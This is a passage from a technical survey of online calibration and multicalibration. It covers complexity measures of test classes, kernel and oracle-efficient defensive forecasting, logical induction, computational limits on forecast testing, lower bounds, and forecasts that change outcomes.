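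A class can also contain every rule that depends only on the last ten outcomes. There are 1,024 possible records of ten outcomes, and a rule can count or ignore each one, so the class has $2^{1024}$ rules. The natural logarithm of that number is about 710. For the last 20 outcomes the logarithm is about 727,000, so the guarantee needs many millions of rounds. The class of every rule that depends on the whole record is as hopeless as the class of all lists of rounds.

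For tests that ignore the history and depend only on the forecast, a simpler measure is enough, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of points from which the tests in a class can pick out every possible subset. The class "forecasts between $a$ and $b$" has dimension 2, because intervals can pick out any subset of two forecasts, but no interval contains 0.2 and 0.8 without also containing 0.5. Because the forecaster can round all forecasts to a grid, the tests matter only at points known in advance. On a grid of $m$ points, a class of dimension $d$ can pick out at most about $(em)^d$ subsets. Foster and colleagues deduce that the average bias can fall like $\sqrt{d\ln T/T}$.

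### Cutoffs on a line

When tests depend on the context or the history, an adversary may choose the points at which they matter. Suppose each round comes with a reading between 0 and 1, and a test counts the rounds with readings above some cutoff. The class of these tests has VC dimension 1, because no cutoff selects the lower of two readings without the higher one.

If the readings arrive at random, this class is easy to handle. The forecaster can use 99 cutoffs that divide the readings into 100 roughly equal groups. Any cutoff named later lies within one of these groups, so it disagrees with a neighbouring cutoff on at most about 1 percent of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, that changes the bias by at most about 10.

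An adversary can make multicalibration impossible for the same class. The adversary flips a fair coin for each outcome and chooses each reading by halving a range, continuing in the lower half after an outcome of 1 and in the upper half after a 0.

| Round | Reading | Outcome | Range left for the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 to 0.5 |
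| 4 | 0.4375 | 1 | 0.375 to 0.4375 |
| 5 | 0.40625 | 0 | 0.40625 to 0.4375 |

The test "readings above 0.42" now selects exactly the rounds with outcome 1. It uses only the context, but the forecasts are as biased on it as on a test that uses the outcome. Because the outcomes are coin flips, the expected absolute error is 0.5 in every round, whatever the forecast. Over 1,000 rounds, the absolute biases above and below the final cutoff therefore add up to 500 on average, so the larger one is at least 250 on average. Vovk uses a similar construction, in which a threshold rule is always right and the outcomes always contradict the forecaster.

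The Littlestone dimension measures how long such a search can continue. Suppose an opponent names contexts one at a time, choosing each after seeing the earlier answers, and someone else answers "count" or "don't count" to each. The dimension is the largest number of steps for which the opponent can choose contexts so that, whatever the answers, some test in the class agrees with all of them. For a class with finite Littlestone dimension $d$, Foster and colleagues show that at most $(eT)^d$ patterns are needed, so the average bias can again fall like $\sqrt{d\ln T/T}$. Cutoffs on a line have infinite dimension because the opponent can keep halving the range indefinitely.

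Limited precision ends the search. If an instrument has 65,536 possible readings, the search can halve the range only 16 times. The class then contains only 65,537 cutoffs that behave differently, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11.1.

If the data come from a fixed distribution, a class can be wide enough to include groups that nobody has identified yet. Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024), in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, consider people who belong to hidden clusters. They put all plausible clusterings into the test class and make forecasts that work for all of them at once, instead of using the obvious method of learning the clusters first and then forecasting for each. They measure the size of this class by its pseudodimension, which extends the VC dimension to tests with fractional weights.

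The combined method's error over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{T}$, compared with $T^{2/3}$ for clustering first. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 compared with 10,000 for a million rounds. Clustering first also requires well-separated clusters, while the combined method doesn't. An auditor who identifies the clusters later, from the complete data, can then expect small bias on each of them.

### A price for irregular tests

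The adversary in the cutoff example needs a test that changes abruptly. After 12 halvings, all later readings lie within 0.00025 of one another, so a test whose weight rises gradually gives them almost the same weight. Vovk's kernel version of defensive forecasting covers an infinite space of gradual tests, with a bound for each test that depends on how irregular the test is.

Each test $f$ in the space has a norm $\|f\|$, which is larger the more sharply the test varies. Vovk proves that one forecasting strategy guarantees

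$$\Big|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(f(x_t,p_t,y_t)-\bar f_t\big)\Big| \le 2c\,\|f\|\sqrt{T}$$

for every test in the space and every $T$ at once. As before, $\bar f_t$ is the average value of $f$ if the outcome comes from the forecast. The constant $c$ is the largest value that a test of norm 1 can take.

The proof represents each round by a vector $\Phi$, possibly with infinitely many entries, such that every test in the space is a weighted sum of the entries. The norm of a test is the length of its vector of weights. Let $\Psi$ be $\Phi$ minus its average under the forecast, so that $\Psi$ has length at most $2c$. By the inequality for changing features, described earlier, the sum of the $\Psi$ vectors over all rounds has length at most $2c\sqrt{T}$. The inner product of this sum with a test's weights is the total for that test, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most $2c\sqrt{T}$ times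 the test's norm.

The forecaster needs only the dot products of these vectors to choose a forecast, and it can compute them with a formula called a kernel, without writing out the vectors. The kernel measures how similar two rounds are, so the forecaster corrects most for errors in earlier rounds that are similar to the current one.

With $c = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.02 per round for a test of norm 1. For a test of norm 50 it is 1 per round, which holds trivially because no forecast can be wrong by more than 1.

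For tests $g$ that weight a single reading between 0 and 1, one can define the norm by

$$\|g\|^2 = \int_0^1 g(x)^2\,dx + \int_0^1 g'(x)^2\,dx .$$

For this space, $c$ is about 1.15 (rounded to 1 in the table). A "ramp" is a test whose weight rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 around a reading of 0.5.

| Test | Norm | Bound per round after 10,000 rounds | Rounds needed for a bound of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
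| Every round | 1 | 0.02 | 10,000 |
| Ramp of width 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.065 | 105,000 |
| Ramp of width 0.01 | 10 | 0.20 | 1 million |
| Ramp of width 0.0004 | 50 | 1.0 | 25 million |
| Sharp cutoff | Infinite | None | Never |

An auditor can choose any of these tests after the last outcome, and the forecaster does not need to know it in advance. The number of rounds a late test needs depends only on how irregular the test is, as measured by its norm. Vovk notes that tests with finite norm can approximate any continuous test as closely as desired, but a closer approximation may have a larger norm and so need more rounds.

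In Vovk's general example, the norm must include derivatives of an order greater than half the number of inputs, which can make it grow quickly as inputs are added. With 20 measurements and the forecast itself as inputs, the norm includes all derivatives up to the eleventh order, so even a moderately uneven test can have an enormous norm.

*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends the kernel guarantee to outcomes other than 0 and 1. Its algorithm keeps the $\sqrt{T}$ bound, and its total computing time grows almost in proportion to the number of rounds. One example is a joint forecast of rainfall in all 50 US states. The tests can check whether the forecasts have the right average for each state and the right correlations between states, such as the correlation caused by storms that hit both Massachusetts and Rhode Island.

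Another example is predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The tests are all linear functions of a fixed numerical representation of the preceding text, such as the one a frozen language model computes. If the representation has norm at most 1, the bound for a test of norm 1 is $4/\sqrt{T}$ per round, or 0.04 after 10,000 rounds. Someone can choose the linear function after the last round, but the forecaster must have the representation from the start.

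### Searching a class without listing it

For classes without a convenient kernel, researchers use "oracle-efficient" algorithms. The oracle is an existing program that searches the class, for example by fitting a decision tree to the forecaster's past errors. The forecaster uses this program to find a tree on which the bias is large, instead of keeping a total for every tree.

This can't work for every class. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) cites a 2016 result by Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren that, against an adversary, an algorithm with only an optimizer needs roughly at least the square root of the class size in time to make its regret per round vanish. For the $10^{400}$ typed formulas, that would be about $10^{200}$ steps. Recent papers therefore add assumptions about the contexts or use a stronger oracle.

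Ghuge, Muthukumar and Singla (2025), in *Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online $\ell_1$-Multicalibration*, begin with a method that lists the tests in the class. If the class is infinite, they list a cover, which is a finite set of tests such that every test in the class is within $\beta$ of one of them in every context. The multicalibration error per round is then of order $T^{-1/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors, plus $\beta$. The list can still be very long, and for linear tests of five features with total weight at most 1, the running time over 10,000 rounds is of order $100^5$, or 10 billion.

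Their second method calls an optimizer once per round and has an error per round of order $T^{-1/4}$. It requires tests with weights 0 or 1. In addition, either the forecaster must know from the start which contexts will appear, or there must be a small known set of contexts on which any two tests differ at least once. Knowing the contexts in advance rules out the adversary's search for a cutoff, because $T$ known readings allow at most $T + 1$ different cutoffs.

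Hu, Luo and colleagues (2025) use an online learner as the oracle in *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties*. In each round, the learner proposes a weight for the current context before it receives the forecaster's error. Over $n$ rounds, its weights must detect as much bias as the best test in the class, up to a shortfall of order $\sqrt{n}$. The forecaster runs two copies of the learner for each possible forecast value, one for each direction of bias. With a million rounds and about 100 forecast values, that makes about 200 copies.

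This method's multicalibration error is of order $T^{2/3}$, which matches the lower bound in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee holds even if an auditor chooses a different test for each forecast value.

*An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a simpler construction that needs only one learner. In each round, the learner proposes a test $h_t$, and the forecaster then chooses a forecast, or a random mixture of forecasts, for which $h_t(x_t,p)(y-p)$ is at most zero on average whatever the outcome. For 0/1 outcomes, this is the familiar search with a single test. As with the signed experts described earlier, the proposed tests then gain nothing in total. If the class also contains the negative of each test, the average bias on any test in the class is therefore no larger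 than the learner's regret. This bound is of order $\sqrt{T\log n}$ for $n$ tests and $\sqrt{T}$ for an infinite class such as all polynomials of limited degree and size. If outcomes arrive late, as in a study of five-year survival, the forecaster can substitute a learner designed for delayed feedback.

The table compares these methods, leaving out constants, logarithms and the complexity of the class. The first three rows sum errors over all forecast values. The last two rows give a single total for each test, which is easier to keep small.

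| Method | How it searches the class | Main condition | Error over $T$ rounds | For $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghuge and colleagues, first method | Lists it | A finite class or cover | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Ghuge and colleagues, second method | One optimizer call per round | Known or well-separated contexts | $T^{3/4}$ | 31,623 |
| Hu and colleagues | Two online learners per forecast value | Learners with regret of order $\sqrt{n}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
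| Farina and Perdomo, black-box reduction | One online learner | A learner with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 |
| Defensive boosting, described below | One online learner | Regret that shrinks with the forecaster's errors | $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 |

A method that assumes an online learner doesn't avoid the problem with cutoffs. No learner has small regret against an adversary for exact cutoffs on a line, so the learner that the method assumes doesn't exist.

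### Defensive boosting

*Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) applies the idea of a single learner to boosting, which combines many simple predictors into an accurate one. The forecaster runs one online learner for a class of simple predictors and treats each predictor as a test. It also tests whether its own forecasts are correlated with its errors. The resulting guarantee is weaker than multicalibration because errors at different forecast values can cancel.

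The guarantee for the simple predictors extends to their combinations because the bias of a combination is the weighted sum of their biases. If every simple predictor has a bias of at most 100, a combination whose weights add up to 5 in absolute value has a bias of at most 500. As with the kernel norm, the bound is weaker for more elaborate late tests. The forecaster's average squared error also exceeds that of the best such combination by at most an amount of order $\Lambda/\sqrt{T}$, where $\Lambda$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

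Noarov and Roth compared their method with standard online boosting on four real sequences of 0/1 outcomes. Their method had the lowest squared error on two of them, Electricity and Occupancy. On Airlines it practically tied with the best competitors, and on Bank it came within 0.001 of the best one, which combined the forecasts of four boosting methods with 400 learners in total. Each boosting method ran 100 learners and took 20 to 66 times as long per round as their method. On three sequences with numerical outcomes, their method's squared error was 17 to 29 percent lower than that of online gradient boosting. These experiments measured accuracy and did not include tests written after the forecasts.

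The method also provides evidence about when the class is too narrow. Each round is weighted by $|y_t - p_t|$, so a forecast of 0.8 has weight 0.8 if the outcome is 0 and 0.2 if it is 1. Noarov and Roth prove that if the average weight stays high for long enough, no simple predictor in the class does much better than guessing on the reweighted rounds. A variant that runs about $\log T$ copies of the learner extends this guarantee to any stretch of rounds, including one an overseer chooses afterwards.

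An overseer who finds such a stretch knows that searching further among the simple predictors won't help much there. A new kind of test might reveal a pattern, but there may not be one. For example, if the outcomes are fair coin flips and every forecast is 0.5, every round has a weight of 0.5 and no test based on earlier information can improve the forecasts.

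## Tests that need more computation than the forecaster has

In all the methods described so far, the forecaster or an oracle it calls computes each test's weight before the forecast. For some tests, this takes more computing time than the forecaster has. A guarantee for these tests may exist in theory even though no computer could produce the forecasts.

### Infinite lists of tests

A forecaster can pass infinitely many tests at once if the list of tests is fixed in advance. Lehrer proved this for any countable set of tests, meaning a set that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved a version that also sorts the rounds by forecast value.

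The basic device is to give less weight to tests further down the list. Let test number $k$ have the weight $w_k = 1/(k(k+1))$. The weights are then 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and add up to 1. If no test jumps as the forecast changes, the forecaster can apply defensive forecasting to the weighted sum of the squared biases, which grows by at most 1 per round. After $T$ rounds,

$$\sum_k w_k B_k^2 \le T, \quad\text{so}\quad |B_k| \le \sqrt{k(k+1)\,T} .$$

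The bound becomes useful much later for tests far down the list. The table shows how many rounds the bound takes to fall to 0.01 per round, for these weights and for weights that halve at each step.

| Test number | Weights $1/(k(k+1))$ | Weights $2^{-k}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 1.1 million | 10.2 million |
| 100 | 101 million | about $10^{34}$ |
| 1,000 | 10 billion | about $10^{305}$ |

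With exponentials instead of squares, the wait grows only with the logarithm of $1/w_k$, but it still has no upper limit. The forecaster can avoid evaluating infinitely many tests by ignoring those numbered above $t$ in round $t$. Test $k$ then starts in round $k$, and this delay adds less than $k$ to its bias.

Lehrer's method also divides each test's error by the number of rounds the test has selected so far. The average bias on those rounds tends to zero even if the test selects rounds more and more rarely, as long as it never stops selecting them. The theorem does not give a rate of convergence.

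There are only countably many computer programs, so Lehrer's theorem covers every test that a computer can run. However, he notes that the forecasting scheme for these tests is not computable. Suppose a deterministic program passed them all. Another program could compute its forecasts from the record, so "forecast below 0.5" and "forecast of 0.5 or more" would be computable tests, and Dawid's adversary would make the program fail at least one of them. Lehrer's construction cannot be run as a program because no program can list exactly those tests that always finish running.

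### A forecast that no outcome can discredit

Leonid Levin took the idea of a complete list to its limit. Vovk used a lemma of Levin's to derive the one-round result for defensive forecasting. In Levin's setting, the forecaster makes a single forecast $P$, a probability distribution over the possible outcomes, such as all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. A test of randomness gives each outcome $\omega$ a score $t(\omega, P) \ge 0$, with an average of at most 1 under $P$. A very high score is strong evidence against $P$, as a large gain is in Vovk's testing protocol.

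Levin proved that for every such test there is a forecast $P$ with

$$t(\omega, P) \le 1 \quad \text{for every outcome } \omega .$$

The score must be lower semicontinuous, as Vovk required of the tester's gains. The minimax argument behind Takemura's lemma also proves this result, taking the tester's gain to be the score minus 1. It shows that there is a forecast for which no outcome gives a positive gain, so no outcome gives a score above 1.

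Suppose, for example, that the test compares the forecast $p$ with a rival's probability of 0.7, and scores $0.7/p$ if the outcome is 1 and $0.3/(1-p)$ if it is 0. Only a forecast of 0.7 keeps the score from exceeding 1 under both outcomes, because outcome 1 scores above 1 at any lower forecast and outcome 0 does at any higher one.

Canel (2026), in *A Randomness Test Formalism for Neutral Measures and Beyond*, mentions two other proofs, one by Péter Gács using Sperner's lemma (a result about colourings of triangles and their higher-dimensional analogues) and one by Adam Day and Joseph Miller using a fixed-point theorem. Canel describes the subject as an arms race. A more elaborate forecast gives the tests more information to use against it, but Levin's lemma shows that the forecasts win.

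The lemma applies even to a universal test, which combines all tests whose scores a program can approximate from below. A program can list these tests because it can cut off any candidate that is about to break the rule on average scores. The universal test is the sum of the listed tests, with weights that halve at each step. If any test on the list gives an outcome an infinite score, so does the universal test. A neutral measure is a forecast that passes the universal test on every outcome. It must give a positive probability to every sequence that a program can generate, including an endless run of 0s and the binary digits of π.

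*Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (2011) gives a short argument that no computer can produce a neutral measure. If a program could compute the forecast, another program could build a sequence bit by bit, always choosing a next bit with a conditional probability of at most 2/3. The forecast would give the first 100 bits a probability below $3 \times 10^{-18}$. Because the sequence comes from a program, the universal test would detect it. In *Uniform test of algorithmic randomness over a general space*, Gács proved the stronger result that, when the outcome is a whole number or infinity, no program can even approximate a neutral forecast steadily from above or from below.

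Vovk points out that the forecaster is computable again if it faces one computable testing strategy instead of the universal test. Logical induction goes further by having a computable forecaster face a growing set of testers.

### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements, such as "the millionth digit of π is 7", while a slower process proves theorems one by one. They note that the statements could also be about observations, such as the pixels of a webcam image.

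The testers are traders who buy and sell shares in statements, and the forecaster must trade with them at its stated probabilities. A share pays \$1 if the statement is true. Suppose the forecaster keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader who buys one share a day risks a limited amount until the proof appears, and gains 50 cents a day from then on. A trader exploits the forecaster if the trader's possible losses are bounded but the possible gains are not. The algorithm prevents exploitation by any polynomial-time trader, meaning one whose computing time on day $n$ is at most a fixed polynomial in $n$.

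The construction has four steps:

1. **List the traders.** The algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that runs out of time makes no trade that day. Because of the time limits, a computer can list these traders, which it could not do for all computable tests.
2. **Admit them gradually.** Trader $k$ may trade from day $k$ onwards.
3. **Cap their losses.** For each budget of $b$ dollars, a copy of the trader makes the same trades, scaled down where necessary so that it cannot lose more than $b$. This copy has the weight $2^{-k-b}$. With these weights, all the copies together can lose at most \$2.
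4. **Set the prices.** On day $n$, the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trade gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true.

Such prices exist because each trade must vary continuously with the prices. Suppose the price of every share the traders want to buy goes up, and the price of every share they want to sell goes down. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some set of prices does not change under this adjustment. At those prices the traders buy only shares already at \$1 and sell only shares already at \$0, so they cannot gain. The algorithm closely approximates these prices by trying one set after another.

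The daily limits add up to less than \$1. Since the other copies lose at most \$2 in total, the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ cannot gain more than $3 \cdot 2^{k+b}$ dollars. This limit is finite, so the trader does not exploit the forecaster, but the limit is about \$100 million for trader 20 with a budget of \$5.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the resulting forecasts are unbiased in a limited sense. Their result covers any sequence of statements that a fast program can write down and that are all eventually proved or refuted. A test weights these statements by a fast rule that varies continuously with the prices, and the weights must add up to infinity. The average bias on such a test comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to zero.

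The average bias need not converge, however. In one example, statements come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the statements in a cluster are true or false together, depending on a digit of π that is too hard to compute. A forecaster who cannot predict the digit should give each statement a probability of 0.5. If the fourth cluster turns out true, the average forecast over the first 1,111 statements is at least 0.40 too low. If the next cluster turns out false, the average becomes too high. The bias converges to zero if a fast program can determine whether each selected statement is true before the forecaster has to predict the next one. This resembles the usual forecasting protocol.

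These properties hold only in the long run, and the theorem gives no useful rate. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can compute, for every provable statement and every level below 1, a day from which the probability will stay above that level. With such a program, one could decide whether any given statement is provable, which is impossible. One would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a level that the probability fails to exceed on or after the day computed for it. Exactly one of the two searches would succeed.

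The algorithm is also impractical, with a running time described as "abysmal" in the paper that introduced it. A test that someone invents later is already on the list if it is fast enough, but it may be very far down. There are $2^{100}$ programs of 100 bits, so at least half of them come after position $2^{99}$ in any list. Traders that use those later programs would not start trading until more than $10^{29}$ days had passed.

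### A test that requires factoring

In logical induction, the forecaster needs more computing time than any trader it has admitted, because it simulates them all. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) studies forecasters with less computing power. Each test examines a finite record and returns "pass" or "fail". A forecaster who states the true probabilities must pass with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.05.

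In their first result, the tester has somewhat more computing time than the forecaster. The tester runs the forecaster's program and builds a sequence in which every outcome has a forecast probability of at most 1/2. After ten rounds, the forecaster has given this sequence a probability of at most 1/1,024. The test passes everyone unless this sequence occurs, and then fails anyone who gave it a probability below $\varepsilon$. A truthful forecaster seldom fails, because a sequence with a true probability below $\varepsilon$ seldom occurs. But if nature always produces the sequence, the forecaster whose program the tester ran always fails.

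One sequence can defeat every program with a given time limit. The tester numbers the programs and targets one per round, in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. The tester targets every program infinitely often, so the probability each program assigns to the sequence eventually falls below $\varepsilon$.

In the second result, the test is easy to run but hard to pass. The outcomes spell a number in binary, followed by its prime factors. For example, ignoring the markers for repeated factors, they may spell 91, then 13 (1101) and 7 (111). If the factors are wrong, the forecaster passes. If they are right, the test multiplies the probabilities the forecaster gave to the factors' bits, and the forecaster fails if the product is below $\varepsilon$. For a forecaster who says 0.5 for each of the seven bits, the product is 1/128, or about 0.008, which fails if $\varepsilon$ is 0.05.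 A forecaster who factors 91 as soon as it appears can predict every bit and pass.

Running the test only requires multiplying the factors and checking that they are prime, and both are fast. A truthful forecaster again fails with probability below $\varepsilon$, because such a forecaster fails only if the correct factors appear when their true probability is below $\varepsilon$.

Suppose a forecaster passes the test regardless of the outcomes. One can give it any number and draw the remaining bits at random with the probabilities it forecasts. Each attempt produces the correct factors with probability at least $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = 0.05$, at least one of 60 attempts succeeds about 95 percent of the time, and one can identify it by multiplying the factors. A fast forecaster that passes the test therefore provides a fast method of factoring, so no fast forecaster can pass if no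 such method exists.

The same idea works for a test of bias if the outcomes are the bits of the product of two 512-bit primes, followed by the bits of the larger prime. The test selects the rounds on which the next bit of the larger prime is 1. There are about 256 such rounds, all with outcome 1, so a forecaster who predicts 0.5 on them has a bias of about −128. The product determines the test's weights before any of these rounds begins, but computing them then requires factoring the product. An auditor who sees the complete record can read the weights from it.

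*Expressible inspections* (2013) notes that polynomial-time methods exist for passing calibration tests. These methods do not help here because they need each test's weight before the forecast.

The result depends on the assumption that factoring is hard. This assumption concerns how the computing time grows as the numbers get longer, so a polynomial-time algorithm would refute it, but a faster way to factor numbers of one particular length would not. A polynomial-time algorithm already exists for quantum computers, so a forecaster with a large enough quantum computer could pass the tests.

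Fortnow and Vohra also construct a test that does not depend on factoring. Its outcomes record an exchange in which a powerful prover answers random questions from a fast checker to convince it that a statement is true. To pass, a forecaster must in effect supply the prover's answers, which would let it solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but unlimited time. Deciding who can win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size, is among the hardest problems in this class.

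### When the overseer gets more computing power

An overseer with a faster computer can find bias in forecasts that passed every earlier test. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if late digits of π are hard to predict, their forecaster learns to assign about 10 percent probability to "this digit is 7". Suppose 100 of 1,000 such digits turn out to be 7s. The forecasts look unbiased to an overseer who cannot compute the digits, but one who can compute them can select exactly those 100 rounds, on which the bias is −90. This bias shows that more computation would improve the forecasts, but not that the forecaster could have done better with the computing time it had.

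A guarantee can cover the new test if the forecaster can compute the digits in time. But preparing for slower tests can take a lot of computation. With 1,000 tests that take one second each, a forecaster that runs them one after another needs about 17 minutes per round. If each test takes an hour, it needs about 42 days.

The overseer can also compute each round's weight and announce it before the forecast. The forecaster then needs no extra computing power, because the one-round lemma requires only the current weight. If the overseer computes the weights after the outcomes are known, and the forecaster could not have computed them earlier, the guarantee does not bound the bias.

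## Tests that depend on the forecasts, and test classes the forecaster influences

An overseer who computes a test's weights after the outcomes are known can also see which forecasts were wrong and may choose tests accordingly, in which case the forecaster influences its own tests. Suppose a hospital forecasts each patient's chance of needing to return within a month. A test may depend on the forecast, such as a test on "patients with a forecast above 0.8". The outcome may also depend on the forecast, if nurses phone high-risk patients and fewer of them come back as a result. The list of tests may depend on the forecaster's record, if auditors write new tests only for wards where they have noticed errors.

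### Three tests that force an error

Tests that read the forecast can make some error unavoidable even when the outcomes react to nothing. The proof in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* uses a sequence in which the context tells the forecaster the true probability. For a million rounds, the contexts cycle through 0.25, 0.26 and so on up to 0.75, and each outcome is 1 with exactly that probability. There are three tests:

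| Test | Rounds it selects |
|---|---|
| "High" | The forecast is at least 0.001 above the true probability |
| "Low" | The forecast is at least 0.001 below the true probability |
| "Close" | The forecast is less than 0.001 from the true probability |

Suppose the forecaster always states the true probability. Then the "close" test selects every round. Each of the 51 forecast values comes up about 19,600 times, and chance alone produces a bias of about 53 at each, either positive or negative. The multicalibration error is the sum of the absolute biases, or about 2,700. If biases at different values could cancel, the total would typically be only about 380.

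A forecaster judged only on calibration can improve its score by slightly misreporting probabilities. Suppose the forecasts of 0.50 have a bias of +50 because 1s have been rarer than expected. The forecaster can then say 0.50 in later rounds where the true probability is 0.51. Each of these forecasts is too low by 0.01 on average, so about 5,000 of them cancel the bias. This no longer works with the three tests, because the 5,000 forecasts count under "low", where they build up a bias of about −50, and the original +50 remains under "close". Shifts smaller than 0.001 still count as "close", but over a million rounds they can change the total by at most 1,000.

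The proof covers every forecaster in two cases. In the first, the forecaster is expected to be at least 0.001 from the truth in a quarter of the rounds or more. The errors on "high" are then positive on average, and those on "low" are negative. Their expected sizes add up to at least 250,000 × 0.001 = 250, so one of the two tests has an expected error of at least 125.

In the other case, most forecasts are close to the truth, and chance errors build up under the test "close". The forecaster can use earlier errors to choose when to be honest, but must choose before seeing the next outcome. The proof shows that choosing this way cannot keep the chance errors small.

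For general $T$, the sequence uses about $T^{1/3}$ probabilities, and the margin that separates "close" from the other two tests shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$. The error then grows at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$ in both cases. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) reuses the sequence to show that its method for correcting another forecaster's probabilities is optimal up to constant factors.

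The honest forecaster in this example knows every probability exactly, so an overseer who finds an error of about 2,700 in a million rounds has no evidence that the forecasts were bad.

### What different tests cost

The table compares the error that some method can guarantee with the error that no method can avoid in general. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Tests | Guaranteed by some method | Unavoidable | For $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
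|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | $T^{0.663}$ | $T^{0.544}$ | Between 1,800 and 9,500 |
| Tests that may read the forecast | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$, even with three tests | 10,000 |
| A fixed number of 0/1 tests that ignore the forecast | As for calibration only | As for calibration only | Between 1,800 and 9,500, times a factor that depends on the number of tests |
| About $(\log T)^3$ tests that ignore the forecast | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |

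Per round, the error for tests that read the forecast is 0.01, while the lower bound for calibration alone is about 0.002. Nobody knows whether a method can reach 0.002. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the exponent 0.663, the first explicit exponent below 2/3. Its forecaster uses the kind of dishonesty described above, storing bias at some forecast values and removing it when the true probability falls on the side that offsets it. The proven advantage over $T^{2/3}$ is about 5 percent at a million rounds and would reach a factor of two only after about $10^{81}$ rounds.

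Tests that don't depend on the forecast are easier to handle because the forecaster knows which of them apply before it has to forecast. With the tests "over 60" and "smoker", there are four kinds of patient, and the forecaster can run a separate calibration algorithm for each. For $k$ tests, this takes up to $2^k$ algorithms. If each has an error of $n^{0.663}$ over $n$ rounds, two tests raise the total error by a factor of at most 1.6, and ten tests by a factor of at most about 10. The method fails for tests that depend on the forecast, because the forecaster would have to choose an algorithm before knowing which tests apply.

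If the number of tests grows with $T$, the problem is no longer easier when the tests ignore the forecast. The proof uses tests that each select about half of the possible contexts, in patterns that can be combined to approximate any cutoff. Together, these tests force the forecasts to stay close to the truth, so chance errors build up as before. The best rate is unknown when the number of tests grows more slowly than $(\log T)^3$.

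Tests that depend on the forecast allow a smaller error if their weights change gradually with it. For gradual tests that depend only on the forecast, the best known upper bound on the error is of order $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000 for a million rounds. The earlier lower bound was only of order $T^{1/3}$, or 100, but *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves one that matches the upper bound.

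### Advisers who second-guess the forecaster

An adviser's recommendation can also depend on the current forecast. People often give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so a useful adviser might move the forecast towards 1/2. Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, calls such advisers "second-guessing". Each announces a rule $\gamma$ before the forecast, and its recommendation for a forecast $p$ is $\gamma(p)$.

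If every rule is continuous, the forecaster can keep its total squared error within

$$\frac{\ln K}{2}$$

of every adviser's, where $K$ is the number of advisers. For 1,000 advisers this is about 3.5, however many rounds there are. The proof limits the advisers' capital in the same way as the defensive forecasting method for sleeping experts, except that the forecaster also takes into account how each recommendation would change with $p$. Vovk notes that it is unclear whether the standard method of combining advice can handle such advisers at all.

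The bound also limits bias. Suppose one adviser lowers every winter forecast by 0.1 and repeats the forecaster's forecast for the rest of the year. If the winter forecasts are all at least 0.1 and are too high by 0.1 on average, this adviser's squared error is lower than the forecaster's by an average of 0.01 per winter day. With 1,000 advisers, this bias can continue for at most about 345 winter days.

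A single adviser guarantees very little, however. If that adviser always moves forecasts halfway towards 0.5, the forecaster can match it by forecasting 0.5 every time, because the adviser then recommends 0.5 too. Adding a good weather model to the advisers prevents this, since the forecaster must then do nearly as well as the model.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) studies forecasts that change the outcomes they predict. For example, many US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give those students extra help. If the help works, a student who was correctly flagged graduates, and the forecast looks wrong. Kim and Perdomo use the term "outcome performativity" for cases where a forecast affects a person's outcome but not the features it was based on, such as past test scores.

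Economists discussed the problem long before there were algorithms for it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, cites Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used fixed-point theorems to prove that forecasts can influence events and still be calibrated.

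Perdomo shows how to find such forecasts efficiently. Defensive forecasting already works against an adversary who sees the forecast, and a public that reacts to forecasts is no harder to handle than such an adversary. After $n$ rounds, one can build a fixed predictor that picks one of the $n$ earlier forecasting rules at random for each new person. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its average bias on every test is at most

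$$\frac{R(n)}{n} + 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\text{number of tests}) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

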